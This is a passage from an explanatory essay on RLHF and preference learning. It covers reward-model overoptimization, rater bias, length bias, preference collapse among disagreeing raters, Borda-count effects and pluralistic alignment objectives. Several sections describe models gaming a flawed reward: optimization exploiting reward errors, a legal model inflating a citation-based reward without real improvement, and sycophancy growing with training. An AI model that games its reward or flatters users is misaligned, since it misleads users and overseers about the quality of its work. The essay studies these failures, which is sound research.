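At first, training mainly replaces ordinary replies with good ones. Once few ordinary replies remain, training can raise the reward further only by replacing good replies with ones that exploit the error in the reward.

The first systematic measurements came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of true quality are expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of the raters, trained other reward models on its verdicts, and optimized against those. The gold reward rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

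gain = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model's size and data. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for example, the gain peaks at a divergence of 20 and disappears at 148. Their online summary, *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, reports that a KL penalty did not increase the gold reward achieved at a given divergence. In their setting, the penalty gave no better trade-off than stopping training earlier.

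Training without a separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and similar methods when win rate replaces gold reward. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in win rate and may have made it worse.

More comparisons raise the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the achievable gain grows roughly as

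√ min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The problem resembles picking the largest of many random numbers from a bell curve, where each further improvement requires many more draws. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by about 40 percent. The formula also implies that K should grow only as fast as log M, since a larger allowance adds risk without adding achievable gain.

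Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak reward followed √log M closely, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. They selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model and did not train a new one, so the result still needs testing in full RLHF.

Whether quality falls depends on whether the reward model's errors favor replies that optimization can find (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). Quality can also stop improving rather than fall. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations raised that reward from −0.5 to 1.7, while the model's true reward stayed near zero. The surface-feature reward was programmed rather than learned from raters, but the gap between measure and goal is of the same kind.

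### Biased raters or a faulty reward model

Experiments with a gold model define its preferences as correct, so they measure only errors in the learned reward. But real raters can prefer the wrong reply. In the opening example, a reward model that gives agreement an advantage of 0.2 has no error, because it correctly predicts that 55 percent of raters will choose agreement. If it gave agreement an advantage of 0.5, the extra 0.3 would be an error in the learned reward, and at β = 0.1 it would multiply the odds of agreement by another factor of 20.

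Errors in the reward model and biases in the raters need different remedies. Developers can find an error in the reward model by showing raters the optimized replies, since the raters will reject what the reward model scored highly. Adding these comparisons to the training data helps, although the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that each round of retraining brings a smaller improvement. If the raters are biased, they will approve of the optimized replies, and the win rate will rise along with the sycophancy. More comparisons from the same raters only make the reward model reproduce their bias more exactly. To detect the bias, developers need a standard other than preference, such as whether the answers are true.

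Length bias comes from both the raters and the reward model. In Singhal and colleagues' datasets, raters preferred the longer reply only slightly more than half the time, yet on WebGPT the correlation between length and learned reward was 0.72. The reward model relied heavily on length because it had learned little else. Better modeling can reduce that reliance, but it can't determine how much of the raters' own preference to remove, because longer answers are sometimes more informative.

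## One reward for raters who disagree

Sycophancy and length bias come from preferences that raters share, but a different problem arises when raters disagree. Suppose 60 percent of a population gives answer A to a question and 40 percent gives answer B. Likelihood training on samples of their answers reproduces the 60/40 split. If the same people vote between the two answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the votes scores A about 0.41 higher than B. With a reference model that gives each answer half the time, the tilted distribution at β = 0.1 gives A 98 percent of the time and B 2 percent.

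Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme form of this, where the model practically ignores minority preferences. A perfect reward model does not prevent it. If raters split 51 to 49, a model trained without a KL penalty would give only the majority's answer.

At β = 1 and with the same even reference, the tilt restores exactly 60/40, because the exponential of 0.41 is 1.5, the odds in the vote. The result depends on the reference as much as on β. If the reference model gives B 90 percent of the time, β = 1 leaves A with only 14 percent, even though most raters prefer A. Real reference models are rarely even. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of replies from Llama-2-7B, the reference model usually gave one reply nearly all of the pair's probability, while the reward model's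 preferences were much less lopsided. They suspect this happens because the replies differ in length, since each extra token lowers a reply's probability.

### A penalty that preserves the split

Xiao and colleagues remove the reference model from the objective and maximize

average of [r(y) − log π(y)]

The second term is the entropy of the model's outputs. Swamy and colleagues' theorem used the same objective, which is highest when each reply's probability is proportional to exp(r). For the 60/40 vote, the objective is 0.92 at a 60/40 split, 0.90 at 50/50 and 0.50 at 98/2. Xiao and colleagues prove that the entropy term is the only one with the matching property, apart from additions that don't affect the optimum.

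The plain version failed on real text. It raised the perplexity of OPT-1.3B, a small language model, from about 7 to 2,344, which means the model was writing gibberish. Meaningless texts vastly outnumber meaningful ones, and without the reference model, only the reward keeps the model from generating them. The working version therefore applies the entropy term only to text that has a high enough probability under the reference model, and applies the usual KL penalty to the rest.

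To test it, Xiao and colleagues compared the model's relative probabilities for two replies with the reward model's preference between them. The average KL divergence between the two fell from 2.23 under ordinary RLHF to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. A divergence of 1.57 is still far from a match, because a model that always gave a reply that the reward model preferred only 21 percent of the time would get the same score. Llama's answers also grew from an average of 108 tokens to 254.

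Matching, like MARA, applies to individual texts, not opinions. If opinion B has ten times as many good wordings as opinion A, and every wording of A scores 0.41 higher than every wording of B, the matched model expresses B 87 percent of the time.

### Lukewarm coffee

A gap of 0.41 fits a population in which 60 people always choose A and 40 always choose B. It fits equally well if all 100 people choose A six times in ten. With two answers the reward is the same for both populations, but with three the difference between the populations matters.

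Dumoulin and colleagues illustrate this with two raters, one who likes iced coffee and one who likes hot coffee. A randomly chosen rater tastes two coffees at random temperatures and picks one, and nobody records which rater chose. In their simulation, a model fitted to the pooled choices under the Luce rule produced lukewarm coffee, which neither rater likes.

An example with three coffees shows why. The table gives each rater's implicit preference distribution, the average of the two, and the distribution that a Bradley–Terry fit recovers if each rater makes half the choices.

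| | Iced | Lukewarm | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Second rater | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Average of the two | 0.405 | 0.19 | 0.405 |
| Fit to pooled choices | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The first rater picks iced coffee over lukewarm 81 percent of the time and the second only 5 percent, so lukewarm wins 57 percent of these comparisons overall. It beats hot coffee by the same margin. Fitting one reward to both raters therefore makes lukewarm the most probable drink, though neither rater gives it more than 19 percent. With β = 0.1 and an even reference, a model trained with RLHF would choose lukewarm 90 percent of the time. Likelihood training on the drinks that the two raters order would instead learn the probabilities in the third row.

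A single rater who liked both iced and hot coffee would not cause this problem, because the third row would be that rater's own distribution and the reward model would recover it. Dumoulin and colleagues tested this contrast on sentences. They paired their earlier simulated rater, built from a model of long sentences, with one built from a model of sentences of up to 20 tokens. When the two took turns at random, the tuned model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either rater's own model did. When one simulated rater had the average of the two distributions, the tuned model wrote both short and long sentences. The researchers separated the two coffee drinkers without knowing who made each choice, but the same method failed on the sentences.

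### Pooled votes as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that a reward model trained on raters who disagree ranks replies by their average chance of being preferred to the other replies, which voting theorists call the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair is compared equally often.

The Borda count can reverse a majority decision. Suppose the 60/40 population also compares a third answer, C. The 60 percent who favor A rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40 percent rank them B, C, A. A gets 60 percent of the vote against each rival, so it averages 60 percent. B gets 40 percent against A but 100 percent against C, so it averages 70 percent. The fitted reward for B is now about 0.31 higher than for A, and at β = 0.1 with an even reference the model gives B 95 percent of the time, although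 60 percent of raters still prefer A to B. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this failure to pick the head-to-head winner among the Borda count's known defects.

Raters can exploit the rule. If A's supporters pretended to prefer C to B, A would have the highest average and win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

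Pooling also discards how strongly raters feel. In their example, a company asks students whether they want its college-admissions assistant to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of the students are well off and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about it, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant benefits students by 3.2 units on average, but it loses the vote by 4 to 1 and gets a reward 1.39 lower than leaving it out. The votes and the reward would be the same if the poorer students gained 2,000 units.

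Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons of this kind. The reward model does recover it when disagreement among raters adds the same sort of random variation to every reply. The Pell Grant example violates that condition because the grant matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other. The researchers also warn that giving full weight to strong feelings would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

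### How far average satisfaction can fall

The Pell Grant example assumes that students always choose what benefits them. If people choose less consistently when they care less, their votes contain some information about strength of feeling. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how much that helps. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for every reply and assume that the user prefers A to B with probability

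σ(s × (u(A) − u(B)))

where s measures how sharply users choose. (Their symbol for it is β, but it has nothing to do with the KL weight.) They then define the distortion of a training method as

highest achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model

for the population on which the method does worst. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that users might get only a third of the satisfaction they could have had.

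With one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e⁻ˢ) / (1 − e⁻ˢ)

even with unlimited users. If a user picks the worst possible reply over the best 1 percent of the time, s is 4.6 and this limit is 2.34. It exists because the logistic function flattens out. At that value of s, a utility difference of 0.01 shifts one user's choice by 1.15 percentage points, so a hundred such users shift the total by 115. One user with a difference of 1 shifts it by only 49. Strong feelings thus count for less than half as much as the same amount of utility spread over many people.

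Nash learning from human feedback reaches this limit without a reward model. Two copies of the model play a game in which the reply that raters prefer wins, and the goal of training is a distribution of replies that no opponent beats more than half the time. The opponents include the model with the highest average utility, so the trained model's average utility can't be too far below that maximum.

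| Method | Distortion with no limit on leaving the reference model | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About s/2 | About s/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | Between about s and a multiple of s² | Can grow exponentially with s, or without any bound |

The approximations are for large s. At s = 4.6, the exact upper bound for RLHF and DPO with no limit is 5.5. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because the two share an optimum.

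The exponential case depends on which pairs the raters see. Gölz and colleagues describe three replies, a, b and c. Most users love c and mildly like a, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, so the rewards for a and b depend on how often each beats c, and the minority's consistent votes for b can give it a higher reward than a. If the reference model almost never produces c, training within the KL limit can only shift the model toward a or b, and it shifts the model toward b, which hardly anyone wants. When the two replies in a pair are not drawn independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large.

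These are worst cases, and the exponential one requires comparison pairs that differ greatly from what the reference model writes. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do under the textbook procedure, where the pairs come from the reference model itself. Developers who take pairs from a pool of other models, as with Olmo 3, have more reason to worry. The theorems also assume that each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. The debate is still open, and the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) lists a reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner".

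### Training on mixtures of opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested what happens to a known split of opinion in real training. They took Pew survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, comparing Democrats with Republicans, people with more education with people with less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For half of the questions, they wrote 25 rewordings each and built training sets in which the first group's answer was favored in 0 to 100 percent of the examples, in steps of 10. In SFT, the model was trained to imitate the favored answer. In DPO, the favored answer was the preferred one in each pair, and the other group's answer was the rejected one. In GRPO, answers were rewarded for matching one group's view, with the group drawn at random in the chosen proportion.

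The researchers trained three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every training sequence began with SFT, and the stages before the last used a 50/50 mixture. They counted how often a model's most probable answer matched each group's. If 70 percent of the examples favored the first group and 85 percent of the matching answers were that group's, the amplification was 15 points. A model whose answers always matched the majority's would average 25 points across the mixtures. The table shows results averaged over the three models and three pairs of groups.

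| Training stages | Amplification on questions covered in training | Amplification on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 |
| SFT, DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 |

On questions outside the training set, the models still leaned toward the group that the examples favored, but less than the mixture did. The lean grew as the first group's share rose from 30 to 70 percent, and leveled off above that. Training on one-sided opinions therefore affects a model's answers even on subjects the training set doesn't cover.

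The scoring explains much of the apparent conflict between the first row and the claim that likelihood training preserves a 60/40 split. The score counts only the model's most probable answer, so a model that gave the two groups' answers 60 and 40 percent of its probability on every question would score 100 percent. When Liu and colleagues used the full answer probabilities instead, amplification shrank for every sequence, and most for SFT. Even this second score can penalize exact copying, because it measures closeness to the groups' real answers, while the training examples contain only each group's most common answer. For example, if the first group splits 55/45 on a yes-or-no question and the second splits 45/55, a model that copies a 60/40 training mixture is more one-sided than either group and scores as 100 percent aligned with the first.

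The models' confidence is better evidence. Liu and colleagues measured it on a scale from 0, for equal probabilities on all options, to 1, for certainty. With a 50/50 mixture, confidence was below 0.25 after SFT, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 after SFT, DPO and GRPO. After SFT, the models still spread probability across the options when their training examples were split, but preference training concentrated it on one option. The sequence with the least amplification also produced the most confident models. They came close to the overall proportions by strongly favoring one group's answers on some questions and the other group's on the rest. A user who asked one of those questions repeatedly would get the same view almost every time.

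Letting the models reason before answering removed most of the amplification on covered questions, though confidence then stayed near 1.

An existing political lean was harder to remove with preference training than with SFT. Liu and colleagues retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had different political leanings. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture made every version equally close to both parties. Balanced DPO left each version near where it had started, and the most partisan versions needed a clear majority of opposing examples to lose their lean. The formula for DPO's optimum predicts this result. Evenly divided votes imply equal rewards, and when rewards are equal, the optimal model is the reference model, which still has the original lean.

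### Separate rewards and other objectives

The most direct response is to learn a separate reward for each rater, or for each cluster of raters with similar tastes, so that a model can offer iced coffee to one rater and hot coffee to the other. This requires knowing who made each comparison, or at least having several comparisons from each person. Gölz and colleagues note that clustering is hopeless if unlabeled users supply one comparison each. Choosing the right reward also requires knowing whom the model is serving.

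If everyone must get answers from the same distribution, developers need a rule for combining the separate rewards. Max-min methods maximize the average reward of the worst-off group. The table compares this rule with the others on the 60/40 question and the three coffees. Its entries hold when RLHF uses an even reference, Nash learning and max-min have no KL penalty, and both sides of the 60/40 question feel equally strongly.

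| Objective | Share of answer A | Share of lukewarm coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training on people's own choices | 60% | 19% |
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 98% | 90% |
| Preference matching | 60% | 40% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 100% |
| Max-min | 50% | 100% |

Nash learning gives the minority nothing on the 60/40 question, because always answering A beats every alternative. It would correct the Borda count's mistake when C is added, and it can handle cyclic preferences, which Bradley–Terry rewards cannot, according to *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026). But its guarantee covers average utility over the whole population and does not extend to subgroups of users, as *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out. Solving a separate game for every combination of group memberships would extend the guarantee to subgroups, but ten overlapping groups could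 require 1,024 games, each with a fraction of the data.

The second column also shows that lukewarm coffee may be the best choice if the two raters must share one pot, since each strongly prefers it to the other's favorite. It is a mistake when the model serves them separately, as chat assistants do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a more cautious approach, using the reward model to detect disagreement. Their model predicts a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score, and the range widens where raters' standards conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which raters judged half the comparisons on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. Given prompts designed to trick an assistant into unsafe behavior, an ordinary reward model scored the unsafe reply higher 25 percent of the time. Judging each reply by the bottom of its range lowered this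 to 13 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. They did not tune a language model with these scores. For matters of taste, judging replies this way would favor those that nobody strongly dislikes, like the lukewarm coffee.

### Questions with a right answer

Preserving a population's split is a poor aim when one answer is correct. If 60 percent of raters choose the right answer to a factual question and 40 percent choose a popular misconception, a model that matches this split repeats the misconception 40 percent of the time. A model trained with RLHF at β = 0.1 would repeat it only 2 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference.

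That limit is sensible, but somebody has to decide which prompts fall on each side of it, and they can't tell from the votes, because a 60/40 split looks the same whether it reflects taste or error. Sharpening the majority's view also improves factual answers only when the majority is right. If 60 percent of raters hold a misconception, a model trained with RLHF at the same setting repeats it 98 percent of the time, while a model that matches the raters' split still gives the correct answer 40 percent of the time.

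Even on matters of opinion, a model that gives each answer as often as people prefer it may not help the person who asks. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, for which it matters whether customers are split 90/10 or 20/80. A model that matches the customers would pick a dish at random in proportion to their preferences, so a manager who asks once would learn almost nothing about the split. An answer that states the proportions would be more useful.
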